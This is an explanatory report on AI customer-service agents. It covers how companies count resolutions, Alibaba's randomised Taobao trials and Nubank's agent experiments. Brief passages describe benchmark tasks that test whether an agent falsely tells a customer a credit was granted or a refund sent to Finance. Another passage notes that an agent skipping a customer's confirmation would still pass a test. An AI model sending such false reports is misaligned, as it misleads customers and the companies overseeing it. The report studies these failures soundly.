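# How reliably AI agents handle customer service and office work without human help

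## What a customer-service agent does and where people remain involved

Customer service is the work of answering people who have bought something from a company: finding a late parcel, changing an address, refunding a broken chair. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades, at first with telephone menus and later with chatbots that follow a script. In the last few years many have turned to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and writes text in reply. An agent is such a model with access to a company's systems. It works through a request in steps and can look up an order or issue a refund along the way. (Call centres have long used "agent" for their human staff. Below, the staff are "workers" and the agent is always the software.)

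Companies that use agents publish very different figures for how often a person still has to help. Some of the difference comes from the software and the difficulty of the requests, but a good deal comes from what each company counts.

### One refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written policy for the agent. A second language model plays the customers. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each.

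The agent first has to verify the customer's identity. Under the shop's policy, it must ask for an email address, or a name and postcode, even when the customer starts by giving a user ID. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a version of the test for telephone calls, the agent also has to ask callers to spell their names letter by letter. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a separate test with its own retail section, uses a customer number and a PIN, and the agent may not guess either. If the PIN is wrong, the agent must refuse and leave the database unchanged.

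The agent then checks the order against the policy. The policy allows returns only for delivered orders, requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and lets a customer return or exchange items only once per order. Davis therefore cannot have both the return and the exchange, so the agent has to work out how much each would save ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange) and let Davis choose.

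Davis picks the return. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". Then it makes a tool call, which is a request to a company system to read or change data. The call names the function for returning delivered items and supplies the order number, the item number and the credit card to refund. The shop's system checks some of this itself. For example, if the card is missing from the customer's profile, the call fails with an error. Other rules exist only in the written policy and hold only if the model follows them. The explicit "yes" is one of these, so an agent that filed the return without asking would not get an error.

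The agent then tells the customer what has happened, and this message can be wrong even when every record is correct. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks set at an online retailer's help desk. One calls for a goodwill credit and a message telling the customer about it, but the agent has no tool for granting credits, so the message would be false. In another, the customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. The agent would be wrong to promise the money, or to say that the request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there.

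After the agent replies, the conversation either closes or goes to a person, a transfer called an escalation no matter who triggers it. The τ-bench shop allows escalation only when the request falls outside the agent's powers. Companies can also base escalation on the amount of money involved. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, describes a seven-step refund procedure for its agent, Fin. The agent asks for the order number, fetches the order, checks the return window (30 days, say) and asks for a description or photograph of the damage. If the refund is below a set amount, such as $100, the agent pays it. Above that amount, it gathers the same information and passes the case to a worker. In both cases, it then tells the customer the outcome and timing.

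When an agent transfers a case to a person, the transfer is more useful if the agent includes what it found. Intercom gives the example of a note about a $299 invoice. In it, the agent reports that it has verified the account and that the invoice is 34 days old, past the 30-day limit, and recommends talking to the account manager before refusing the request. The agent has done nearly all the work, and a person only has to decide whether to make an exception of four days for a large customer.

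### Agents, scripted chatbots and drafting tools

Unlike an older chatbot, an agent chooses its own next step. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The paper uses "workflow" only for a sequence that a developer lays out in advance, even if some of its steps use a language model, so a chatbot can write fluent prose and still follow a script. In an agent, the model chooses each step, looks at the result and continues until it finishes, fails or needs something from the customer.

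Scripts handle combinations of conditions poorly. In promoting its Fin agent, Intercom points out that a process touching five systems, each in one of three states, has 3⁵ = 243 possible paths, and that a script covers the few common ones and sends the rest to people. In practice, agents combine a model with fixed rules. Nubank builds compulsory compliance checks into its agents, and where two look-ups must happen in a fixed order, its engineers put both inside one tool so that the model cannot get the order wrong. Intercom puts date limits and refund thresholds in ordinary code so that they don't depend on the model.

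Agents also differ in which actions they can take. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the technology company T-Tech to answer questions about a referral bonus. All seven of its tools are read-only, so it can explain why a bonus has not arrived but cannot pay one. Its task is therefore much safer than issuing refunds, and its success rate is a poor guide to how well agents that issue refunds would perform.

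A drafting tool suggests replies to a human worker instead of answering customers itself. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The tool diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a message, which the worker could send, change or ignore. Workers with the tool finished chats faster and got better ratings. This result shows how much the tool helped workers, but it cannot show how the tool would do alone, because a worker decided in every chat what the customer would read.

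Alibaba has used all three on its marketplace Taobao. A rule-based chatbot sorted incoming requests, and workers, some using the drafting tool, handled those it could not resolve. In 2024 the company added an agent that handles certain chats itself while a worker supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement.

### Five jobs for people

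People can take over a conversation, approve an action before it takes effect, watch the agent live, review its work afterwards, and write its instructions. These are separate jobs, often in different departments, and a company can remove one while keeping the other four.

People are most visibly involved when they take over a conversation from the agent. At Alibaba, a monitoring algorithm could hand the chat to the supervising worker, or the worker could step in unprompted. Nubank's agent transfers a conversation when the request falls outside its written routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in the proposed answer is low. How well a low-confidence rule works depends on calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers) and discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones).

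When an agent needs a person's approval for a step, it stays in charge of the conversation. Perrott describes how this works in Intercom's product in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*. When the agent reaches a step that the company has marked, it tells the customer that it needs to check something and sends a worker a question with the data it has fetched. The agent resumes once the worker enters a decision. If nobody answers within a set time, a person takes over the conversation permanently. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) says the approver need not work in customer service, so a finance manager can approve a refund from the messaging program Slack. Perrott also recommends the approval step for companies that have not yet connected their refund system. A person issues the refund by hand and the agent reports it to the customer, who sees no difference from an automated refund.

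The workers who supervised Alibaba's agent live could give it only part of their attention. Each of its chats had a designated worker who could follow it on a screen but was also answering other customers. Workers in the trial had about three chats open at once on average. The company added the monitoring algorithm because people could not watch everything.

Reviewers read conversations after they have ended. This is too late to help the customer, but it reveals errors that neither the customer nor the agent noticed. At T-Tech, professional assessors read 674 of the agent's answers. Among other errors, they found that the agent confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, and that it left out when a bonus would arrive. The developers turned these findings into 14 yes-or-no checks and used ten of them to train the agent. Nubank had three analysts label each sample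 conversation and used the majority verdicts to tune automated judges, which are language models that grade conversations against written criteria. The judges extend the review to many more conversations, but the analysts still set the standard.

People also have to write the agent's instructions. Nubank's staff turn the procedures written for workers into ordered steps for the agent, and subject specialists revise them when failures are found. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues measured how much of the information in workers' replies was missing from the agent's sources. They split 2,760 old replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each claim against the documents and records available to the agent. About a quarter lacked full support. Roughly half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's sources. Workers had been answering correctly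 from information the agent could not access, and editors and developers had to supply what was missing.

If a company lets its agent issue refunds under $100 without approval, workers still take over the larger ones, reviewers still read samples, and someone still updates the instructions when the return window changes. Published claims that an agent works "without a human" usually mean only that no worker took over the conversation. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* credits the agent with a resolution as long as the agent sends the final reply, even if a worker approved the draft or supplied the answer. A company whose workers approved every message could therefore report the same rate as one whose workers checked none.

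### What companies count

The containment rate, also called deflection, is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, including those in which the customer gives up.

The resolution rate is the share of requests solved without a person, so it depends on how "solved" is defined. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer writes something like "that helped", and an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A wrong answer therefore counts as a resolution if the customer gives up and leaves. Intercom charges the client $0.99 for it, as for any other resolution, but reverses the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists two other end states: escalated, and abandoned, which covers only customers who left before the agent answered.

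Even one vendor's definitions can conflict. When a worker takes over a conversation during an approval step, Perrott's table of end states lists it as an assumed resolution, but the automation-rate guide lists it as an escalation that does not count.

Zendesk, another large vendor, has at times applied a stricter test. In one version, it waited for 72 hours of silence and had a language model check that the bot's response was relevant. Since May 2026, it has separated "verified" resolutions, where extra signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from merely "contained" ones. Its headline rate used to count only verified resolutions but now includes both kinds (Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026)). If 40 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the old formula gives 40% and the new one 60%, with no change in the service. Zendesk warned its clients to expect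 a rise, and it still bills them only for verified resolutions.

The choice of which conversations to count matters as much. Intercom's automation rate is the share of all conversations in which the agent took part, multiplied by the resolution rate, which is the share of those that it resolved. Intercom later stopped counting the agent as "involved" where it never had a chance to answer, for example because a routing rule sent the customer straight to a worker (Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics*). This change raises the resolution rate even though the agent resolves no more conversations than before, and the automation rate stays the same. Many companies go further and let the agent handle only certain kinds of request, called eligible contacts. At Alibaba these made up less than a tenth of all chats.

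The escalation rate is the share of conversations that go to a person. A high rate can mean that the agent is weak or the company is cautious, and some transfers are part of the design. Intercom bills for a "procedure handoff", in which the agent completes its steps and then passes the case on as instructed. It counts these handoffs in its "outcome rate", so that rate can be high even when many customers are transferred to a person.

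Repeat contact, a customer's return with the same problem within a set period, comes closer to what the customer cares about. Longer periods catch more returns. T-Tech uses 48 hours, while Ni and colleagues used three days and Wang and colleagues used seven, both at the same company. This measure needs a human baseline too. In the seven-day data, customers came back after 43% of chats, although the AI agent had conducted fewer than 2% of those chats. Either workers leave many problems unresolved, or customers return for reasons that no reply would have settled.

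In T-Tech's trial, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a worker (containment), and the repeat contact rate within 48 hours was 28.9%. Subtracting the second figure from the first would not give the share of problems solved, because some of the returning customers may have spoken to a worker the first time. Still, 80.8% is clearly not that share either, and Stoianov and colleagues do not present it as such.

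Satisfaction ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. In the Alibaba trial of the agent, customers rated 17% of chats. Ratings can also change independently of results. With the drafting tool, they rose, but repeat contact did not change significantly. Gupta and colleagues note that transferring hard cases and angry customers to workers tends to raise satisfaction and lower the share of cases that the software handles alone, so a company can improve its average rating through its choice of which cases to transfer.

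### A thousand contacts

Imagine a company that receives 1,000 contacts in a month. It sends 600 to the agent and 400 straight to workers. The agent ends 420 conversations without a transfer and transfers the other 180 to workers. Of the 420 customers who weren't transferred, 60 give up without a solution and another 50 return within a week with the same problem. That leaves 310 whose problem the agent solved.

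| What the company reports | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible conversations that ended without a transfer | 420 of 600 | 70% |
| Eligible contacts solved | 310 of 600 | 52% |
| All contacts solved | 310 of 1,000 | 31% |

All three figures are accurate. The 70% would count as a resolution rate if a customer's silence is treated as success, provided the 60 gave up after an answer and the 50 did not reopen their old conversations. In NewtonX's *Most AI customer service deployments have a resolution problem* (2026), a survey run with the agent vendor Ada, 11% of consumers had abandoned their latest contact without complaining to anyone. The survey also found that 55% of businesses combine their figures for software and workers, so they cannot fill in the table.

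Staffing needs depend on how many conversations still reach workers. They receive the 400 ineligible contacts, the 180 escalations and up to 50 returning customers, for a total of 580 to 630 conversations, down from 1,000. Their hours probably fall by a smaller percentage, because the agent handles the easy conversations.

The company can also raise its headline figure by giving the agent only simpler contacts. If it cuts the eligible contacts to the 400 simplest, and the agent ends 340 of those without a transfer, containment rises from 70% to 85%, even though workers handle 80 more conversations. All of these figures would be the same if a person had approved every refund among the 310.

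### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised trial gives the agent to some workers or customers at random and withholds it from others, so a difference in ratings or repeat contact comes from the agent and not from easier cases. The result applies only to the arrangement tested, so a trial in which workers supervise the agent cannot show what it would do without them.

Company experiments often use the same random assignment to compare a new agent with older software, as T-Tech did with its scripted bot. This shows which software is better, but not how either compares with a human worker. Business figures cover real operations at full scale, but they use the company's own definitions and usually have no comparison group. Surveys record what people remember and believe, so they are weak evidence about rates, but they do reach customers who gave up and whose cases the company's logs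 list as resolved.

In tests with simulated customers, the right answer is known, so Yao and colleagues can compare the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the only correct final state. They can also run the same request many times to measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts. They acknowledge a gap in the database check. An agent that returned the water bottle without waiting for the customer's "yes" would still pass. The shop's rules are also simpler than a real company's, so a score on such a test does not show how many real customers will need a worker.

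## A randomised trial of supervised agents at Alibaba

In August 2024 Alibaba ran a trial on its marketplace Taobao of an agent that answered customers itself while a worker supervised. The company gave the agent to 302 of 647 customer-service workers, chosen at random, and the other 345 answered every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026. Their data cover 680,676 chats from all of August 2024. Alibaba switched the agent on on 15 August, so the two weeks before serve as a baseline.

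For each measure, the researchers took the change among workers with the agent and subtracted the change among workers without it:

effect = (after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without the agent)

This removes lasting differences between workers and the effects of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a sale. Taobao's routing software worked as it had before the trial, so it should not have sent easier customers to either group.

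A language model sorted chats as they came in, and only 5.8% were eligible for the agent. Workers in the comparison group answered their own eligible chats, providing a human baseline for the same kind of request. About 55% of the chats the agent started (calculated from the published category shares) were about payments, compared with 7% of all Taobao chats. After-sales problems, such as returns and refunds, made up only about 12% of the agent's chats but 47% of all chats.

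The agent read the customer's order and earlier chats to work out the problem, asked follow-up questions, and then followed one of Taobao's standard procedures, which set out the permitted actions and template replies. Two programs monitored the chat. One looked for signs of frustration or doubt in the customer's messages, and the other looked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who had to finish any transferred chat and could also step in unprompted.

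In one conversation that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer who had paid 653 asked why only 598 had been refunded. The agent apologised, received a screenshot of the refund, then followed its procedure and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After three rounds, a worker took over, noticed that the customer had not claimed a service fee, and refunded the rest. The customer thanked the worker.

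### Shorter chats, lower ratings

Eligible chats were 16.8% shorter with the agent, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.6). This is a large drop, given that the average rating in the data is 3.57.

The agent may well have led slightly more customers to come back with the same problem within seven days. Wang and colleagues estimate that repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. Because this change was not statistically significant, they take it as a sign that the agent made little difference to whether problems got solved. That reading is a little generous, because the estimate was almost the same (2.5 points) and statistically significant when they repeated the analysis by worker and hour instead of worker and day.

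Workers in both groups answered the other 94% of chats themselves. Among workers who had the agent, ratings of these chats rose by 0.091 points and the chats were 1.8% shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to closer attention by these workers, who switched away from a customer less often and spent about six seconds less per chat in their other open chats, out of a usual 213. Six seconds seems little to explain even a small rise in ratings, so something else may have contributed.

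The small improvement applied to sixteen times as many chats as the loss. Weighting the two effects by their share of chats gives 0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412, or about +0.06 points. The published estimate for all chats is +0.055, which is not statistically significant. A manager who looked only at the averages would see shorter chats and steady ratings, and would miss that the customers who met the agent were noticeably less happy.

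It is harder to tell how much labour the agent saved. Averaged over all kinds, chats were 3.2% shorter. But workers with the agent had as many chats open at once as workers without it, including the chats they were only supervising. Alibaba did not use the agent to give each worker more customers, so the trial cannot show whether fewer workers could have done the same job.

### How the agent's chats ended

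To see what happened when people stepped in, Wang and colleagues sorted the agent's chats by how they ended. They called a transfer "technical" when the request was beyond the agent's abilities and "emotional" when the monitor detected frustration or doubt. They then compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled from the start. They found a match for 11,069 of the 11,507 chats.

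| How the chat ended | Share of 11,069 chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

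The converted durations in the table differ from the published ones (+19.1%, +40.8%, +9.5% and −64.6%) because Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages. Reading them directly makes little difference when an effect is small (it gives 15.5% instead of the 16.8% above), but a coefficient of −0.646 means a chat 48% shorter, because e^−0.646 is 0.52.

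People took over from the agent in 65% of the chats it started. The monitors triggered four out of five of these takeovers, and the supervising workers triggered the rest.

If every worker had the agent, it would finish roughly 2% of all Taobao chats without help. This estimate is not a published result. It multiplies two figures given above, the 5.8% of chats that are eligible and the 35.0% of those that the agent finishes alone. In the trial data the share was only 0.6%, since about half the workers never had the agent and nobody had it for the first two weeks. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article that quotes co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, puts the eligible share at "less than 10%". Even at 10%, the agent would finish only 3.5% of all chats alone.

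The 2% covers chats that the agent finished, whether or not it solved the problem. It excludes customers who were satisfied with Taobao's scripted chatbot, which normally answers first. It is not the share that would go well without supervisors, because nobody knows how the agent would have ended the other 65% of its chats.

The agent finished about 46% of its payment chats alone but only about 8% of its after-sales chats, as calculated from the category shares and the numbers in the table. After-sales problems are nearly half of Taobao's work, so making more chats eligible would probably not have been enough for the agent to finish close to 35% of all chats alone.

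When a worker took over because the agent could not handle the request, the chat took longer, but the rating and the chance of a repeat contact were about the same as if a worker had handled it from the start.

The low ratings for chats that the agent finished alone are harder to explain. Customers came back no more often after these chats than after talking to a worker, yet they rated them almost as badly as chats in which they had become visibly frustrated. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. That fits the data, but so do other explanations. For example, some customers may mark down any reply they think comes from a machine. Multiplying the rating effect for each type of chat by that type's share of all chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. About two thirds of this fall comes from chats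 in which no worker took part, and better takeovers would not have improved those ratings.

### Why late takeovers failed

In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu describes the emotional escalations as the key finding, because a person has to step in to save the chat and may not succeed at all. These chats took longer than similar ones handled by a worker throughout, and the customers came back more often and left much worse ratings.

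Timing is the most likely reason. Technical escalations and unprompted takeovers mostly came early in a chat, while the customer was still fairly calm, whereas emotional escalations came late. Customers had been through roughly seven rounds with the agent before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one, estimated from the average number of rounds that workers handled and their share of the whole conversation. The frustration monitor reacted to what customers wrote, so it could flag a problem only once they were already annoyed.

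Workers also seem to have done less in emotional escalations once they joined the conversation. They sent 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in other escalations. An automated judge scored their messages, and two research assistants who checked a sample mostly agreed with its scores. By those scores, workers took the initiative in 44% of emotional cases and 57% of the others. They also asked fewer useful questions in emotional cases and their solutions were less concrete, though they showed about as much empathy.

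Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, a psychology term for giving up when your actions no longer seem to matter. Workers who expect a bad rating whatever they do may not try very hard. Pay could also discourage effort. Taobao's 38,000 customer-service workers are gig workers, according to Tuck School of Business, and gig work usually pays by the task. If Taobao pays by the chat, workers earn nothing for spending ten extra minutes with an angry customer.

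The effort scores may have a more innocent explanation. A worker who arrives after seven rounds may have less to ask or propose because the agent has already asked the obvious questions and tried the standard solutions.

The comparisons in the table are also less reliable than the main effects. Random assignment supports comparing all eligible chats with the agent to all those without it, but not comparing chats by how they ended, because that depended on how the conversation went. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the category of the problem, the worker's earlier record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, but they could not match on how the conversation would have developed. A chat in which the customer became angry is therefore paired with one that began in the same way but in which the customer may have stayed calm. Some customers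 who grew angry with the agent would also have grown angry with a worker, so the figures for emotional escalation probably overstate the harm.

For the chats that the agent finished alone, the bias is in the opposite direction, because chats in which the customer got visibly upset or asked for something the agent couldn't handle had usually left this group already. Customers still rated the remaining chats, which were the agent's smoothest, 0.858 points lower than a worker's.

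The case for earlier takeovers is still plausible. When workers stepped in unprompted, they put in about as much effort as after a technical escalation, which suggests that when the takeover happens matters more than who starts it. A trial that randomly varied how soon the alarm goes off would settle this. An earlier alarm would also pull workers into chats that the agent could have finished, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

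Alibaba could instead employ workers who only supervise. They would probably notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the agent had annoyed and might slowly lose touch with ordinary service work. Lu doubts that many people would want the job, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it. Taobao shared the supervision among ordinary workers, which brought the small improvement in their other chats but left nobody watching the agent full time. Wang and colleagues don't recommend either arrangement outright.

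### Alibaba's later results

The trial is more than two years old, and the models behind agents have improved a lot since. Better models would probably need fewer technical escalations, which were the most common kind. It is less clear whether they would get better ratings for the chats they finish alone. Customers did not come back more often after those chats, so unsolved problems may not have been what bothered them.

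*AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more recent result from Alibaba.com, the group's wholesale marketplace, where Zhang is president. The strongest model that the company tested completed 61.7% of the tasks in a benchmark. This result is hardly comparable with the much lower 35% on Taobao, which comes from live customers with a worker ready to take over.

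Alibaba also offers shops on its platforms a service agent called Dianxiaomi. *AI客服进入奇点时刻* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade outlet 天下网商, reports that one merchant needed half as many service staff and turned more enquiries into sales after adopting it. This is the merchant's own account, with no comparison group, so it shows at most that some shops are happy with the product.

Lu said in 2026 that the systems were improving but that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely". This opinion deserves some weight, though it is based on data from 2024.

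### When AI only drafted the replies

Earlier in 2024, Alibaba had run a larger trial on Taobao in which workers answered every customer themselves, some with the drafting tool. Ni and colleagues followed 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks before and four weeks after Alibaba gave 2,895 of them the tool.

Having the tool raised a worker's ratings by 0.042 points. The effect is small partly because workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and nearly one in five workers never used them. Using the tool raised ratings by about 0.18 points, which is the effect of having it divided by the increase in use that it caused (0.042 / 0.228). The estimated change in repeat contact was zero, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point either way.

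Ratings rose when workers used the AI's drafts and fell when the agent wrote to customers directly. The earlier trial covered mostly refund requests and the later one mostly payment requests, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of involving a worker. In *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance*, Lin, Lan and Fu (2025) report broadly consistent findings from a field experiment on a large e-commerce platform. Service was better under what they call informed reliance on AI than under reactive oversight of it, especially for complex requests and questions before a purchase. Language models graded the quality, so the result does not show that customers noticed the difference.

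The drafting tool helped lower-rated workers but not higher-rated ones. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their ratings before the trial. In the lowest fifth, having the tool raised ratings by 0.812 points. The gain shrank to 0.185 and 0.076 points in the next two fifths and disappeared in the fourth. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contact rose by 0.9 percentage points.

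The researchers again point to attention as the explanation. When the strongest workers used the tool, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats and replied more slowly towards the end of the conversation, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. About half of their switches were to a chat that was just starting. The tool speeds up the opening of a chat, and strong workers may have used the time saved to open another one, leaving the first customer waiting. Ni and colleagues also checked whether these workers had harder cases, relied more on bad suggestions, deliberated longer over suggestions or had more chats open, and found little evidence of any of these. They describe their evidence as consistent with the attention explanation but not proof of it.

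Part of the apparent harm to the best workers, and of the large gain for the weakest, may also be ordinary drift towards the average. Workers who score unusually high in one month tend to score closer to average in the next, and unusually low scorers tend to rise, regardless of the tool. Comparing workers with and without the tool within each fifth would cancel this out, but the published regressions list no separate time trend for each fifth. They adjust for the worker, the day and some features of the worker's previous day, such as the average number of chats open at once. The estimated effects (+0.81 at the bottom and −0.28 at the top) are also fairly close to the changes in ratings among workers with the tool (+0.80 and −0.16). The estimated effect on all workers together does not have this problem.

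Repeat contact did not clearly improve in either trial. For the drafting tool, Ni and colleagues attribute this to Taobao's rules on what workers could offer, which stayed the same even though the tool helped workers find and explain a solution faster. The agent in the later trial also had to follow standard procedures.

*When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, describes a randomised trial of nearly a million customers in which a large e-commerce platform changed the refunds it offered. Some customers got an AI-generated offer of a partial refund that let them keep the goods, while the rest had to return the item for a full refund. The platform paid out more in refunds but saved on processing, and customers with the new option bought more afterwards, so profits rose overall. There were also signs that some customers had learned to exploit the offer. Because the platform introduced the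 AI and the more convenient refund together, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

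## Company experiments at Nubank and in fraud support

Alibaba's trial tested the August 2024 version of one agent. Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, keeps running experiments in which a new version of an agent serves some customers while an older system serves the rest. The bank publishes the changes in its rates but not the rates themselves, so readers can learn little about how many customers still need a person.

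### How Nubank releases an agent

One of the bank's most frequent requests comes from customers whose first or replacement card hasn't arrived. To build an agent for this, Gupta and colleagues turned the kind of written procedure that workers follow into five steps. The agent greets the customer, fetches the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery time, asks questions that depend on the type of address (such as whether the building has a concierge), and offers a new card if nothing else has worked.

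The agent has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a new card. The model may call a tool again if it gets no clear answer, so the engineers made repeated calls harmless to keep customers from getting two cards. Nubank tends to put fixed sequences of steps inside one tool, partly because of problems with an early design of this agent. In that design, the model checked the status, verified the address and placed the order in separate calls, and it often mixed up the steps or failed halfway, according to Gupta and Braithwaite on the bank's engineering blog.

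Before Nubank releases a new version of its agent, automated judges grade it on real or simulated conversations. If its grades are at least as good as the current version's, Nubank releases it to 1% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, transfers to human staff and errors. If the version does well, Nubank gives it more traffic. When the judges find a failure, the developers trace it to one part of the agent, such as a step in the procedure, and change only that part. Starting at 1% limits the harm from a bad version, though rare errors may not show up in such a small sample.

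The first version, V0, could only search the bank's help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Over ten further versions, Nubank added the step-by-step procedure, tools for tracking and customer data, and a check for frustrated customers so that the agent could transfer them early. It then let the agent order new cards without a worker. It also added rules about which tool to prefer and limits on reply length. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same bank, lists smaller additions, including one that stopped the agent from reissuing a card it had just reissued and another that let it update the delivery address on file.

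Switching to a newer model can break an agent that worked before. When Nubank tried GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, the agent stopped looking up customers' data before it answered. GPT-4.1 had done this without being told to, but GPT-5 followed the instructions more literally, and the instructions didn't mention looking up data. One added instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers.

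### Results for five agents

Nubank measures satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score (tNPS). Right after a contact, a survey asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 6 or less are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to +100. A customer who moves from detractor to promoter changes both percentages, so a rise of 37 points could mean that only 18 or 19 in every 100 customers made that move.

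The bank's other main measure, the self-service rate, is the share of sessions in which the customer completes the case with the agent and doesn't ask for a person. It resembles a resolution rate, but neither Nubank paper gives a way to tell a completed case from an abandoned one.

In June 2026 Gupta and colleagues published live results for five agents. The table gives them in percentage points, starting with the largest gain in self-service:

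| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction (tNPS) | Satisfaction gap to expert workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

Much of the +29 for card delivery probably comes from letting the agent order new cards. Ordering a new card was the most common way to solve these cases, and a worker had to do it until the agent could. The baseline was also weak. Gupta and colleagues describe it sometimes as the bank's legacy support system and sometimes as V0, which could not look up deliveries.

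Customer satisfaction can rise sharply while customers still need human help almost as often. The debt management agent helps people with overdue loans choose a repayment plan. Its satisfaction score rose by 40 points, but only about three more customers in a hundred managed without a worker. With the agent that explains products, slightly fewer customers managed without a worker than with its predecessor, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary failures in requests to the language model.

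Without the absolute rates, it is hard to tell how even the largest gain would affect staffing. An increase of 29 points could take the card delivery agent from 20% to 49%, leaving about half of the customers to workers, or from 60% to 89%, leaving about one in nine. Nubank's other figures don't provide these rates. In *Building Reliable Agents*, a 2025 conference talk, Nubank's Sayantan Mukhopadhyay said that the bank received almost 8.5 million contacts a month and that language models were the first to handle 60% of chats, though they didn't necessarily solve them. An older promotional claim in FF News was that the bank's AI resolved up to half of the simplest inquiries without a worker.

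The researchers also have a stake in the results. Everyone who wrote the June paper worked at Nubank, and one of them, Rohan Ramanath, is general manager of its central AI group, according to Nubank (2026). Two of the follow-up paper's co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator that the paper evaluates. Live comparisons are less prone to wishful thinking than a company's own success stories, but Nubank still chose which agents and measures to publish.

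### Why the gap to human workers is hard to interpret

Nubank calculates satisfaction separately for agents and workers, so customers whom the agent transfers no longer count towards its score. Suppose workers score higher than the agent on both easy cases (70 against 60) and hard ones (30 against −20). If the agent keeps the easy cases and transfers all the hard ones, it scores 60 and the workers score 30, so the agent looks 30 points better.

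Transferring frustrated customers early may have contributed to the card delivery agent's 37-point gain, but it can't fully explain it, because fewer customers needed a person than before. The gap between the agent and expert workers is much less reliable, because the workers get the cases that the agent can't handle.

The follow-up gives another reason for caution. Nubank has replaced the card delivery agent with a card management agent that covers a wider range of card problems. When Alcobaça and colleagues compared the two live, the newer agent scored 36.7 points higher on satisfaction (95% confidence interval 32.8 to 40.6) and 4.9 points higher on self-service (4.1 to 5.7). But in the June table, the card delivery agent trailed expert workers by 10 points and the card management agent trailed them by 1.1, a difference of only about 9 points.

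If all of these figures are right, either the workers in the card management comparison scored about 28 points higher than those in the card delivery comparison, or the card delivery agent did much worse in the later test than in the earlier one. The second could have happened if the agent received requests outside its narrow range. In either case, scoring close to expert workers is not good evidence that an agent could take over their cases.

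### Building the automated judges

Surveys reach only some customers, so Nubank also has automated judges check every conversation, according to Gupta and Braithwaite. For the card delivery agent, Gupta and colleagues built five judges, each answering one yes-or-no question. The analysts who labelled the example conversations also explained their verdicts in writing.

An optimisation program called GEPA then rewrote the judges' instructions. In each round, a stronger model studied a judge's mistakes together with the analysts' explanations and proposed new wording, and the program kept the versions that did better. Gupta and colleagues tested the final wording on the 30% of labelled examples that they had held out. They report accuracy for four of the five judges:

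| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner verdict | First instructions | Rewritten instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Whether the agent collected the address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Whether the agent checked delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Whether replies were concise | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

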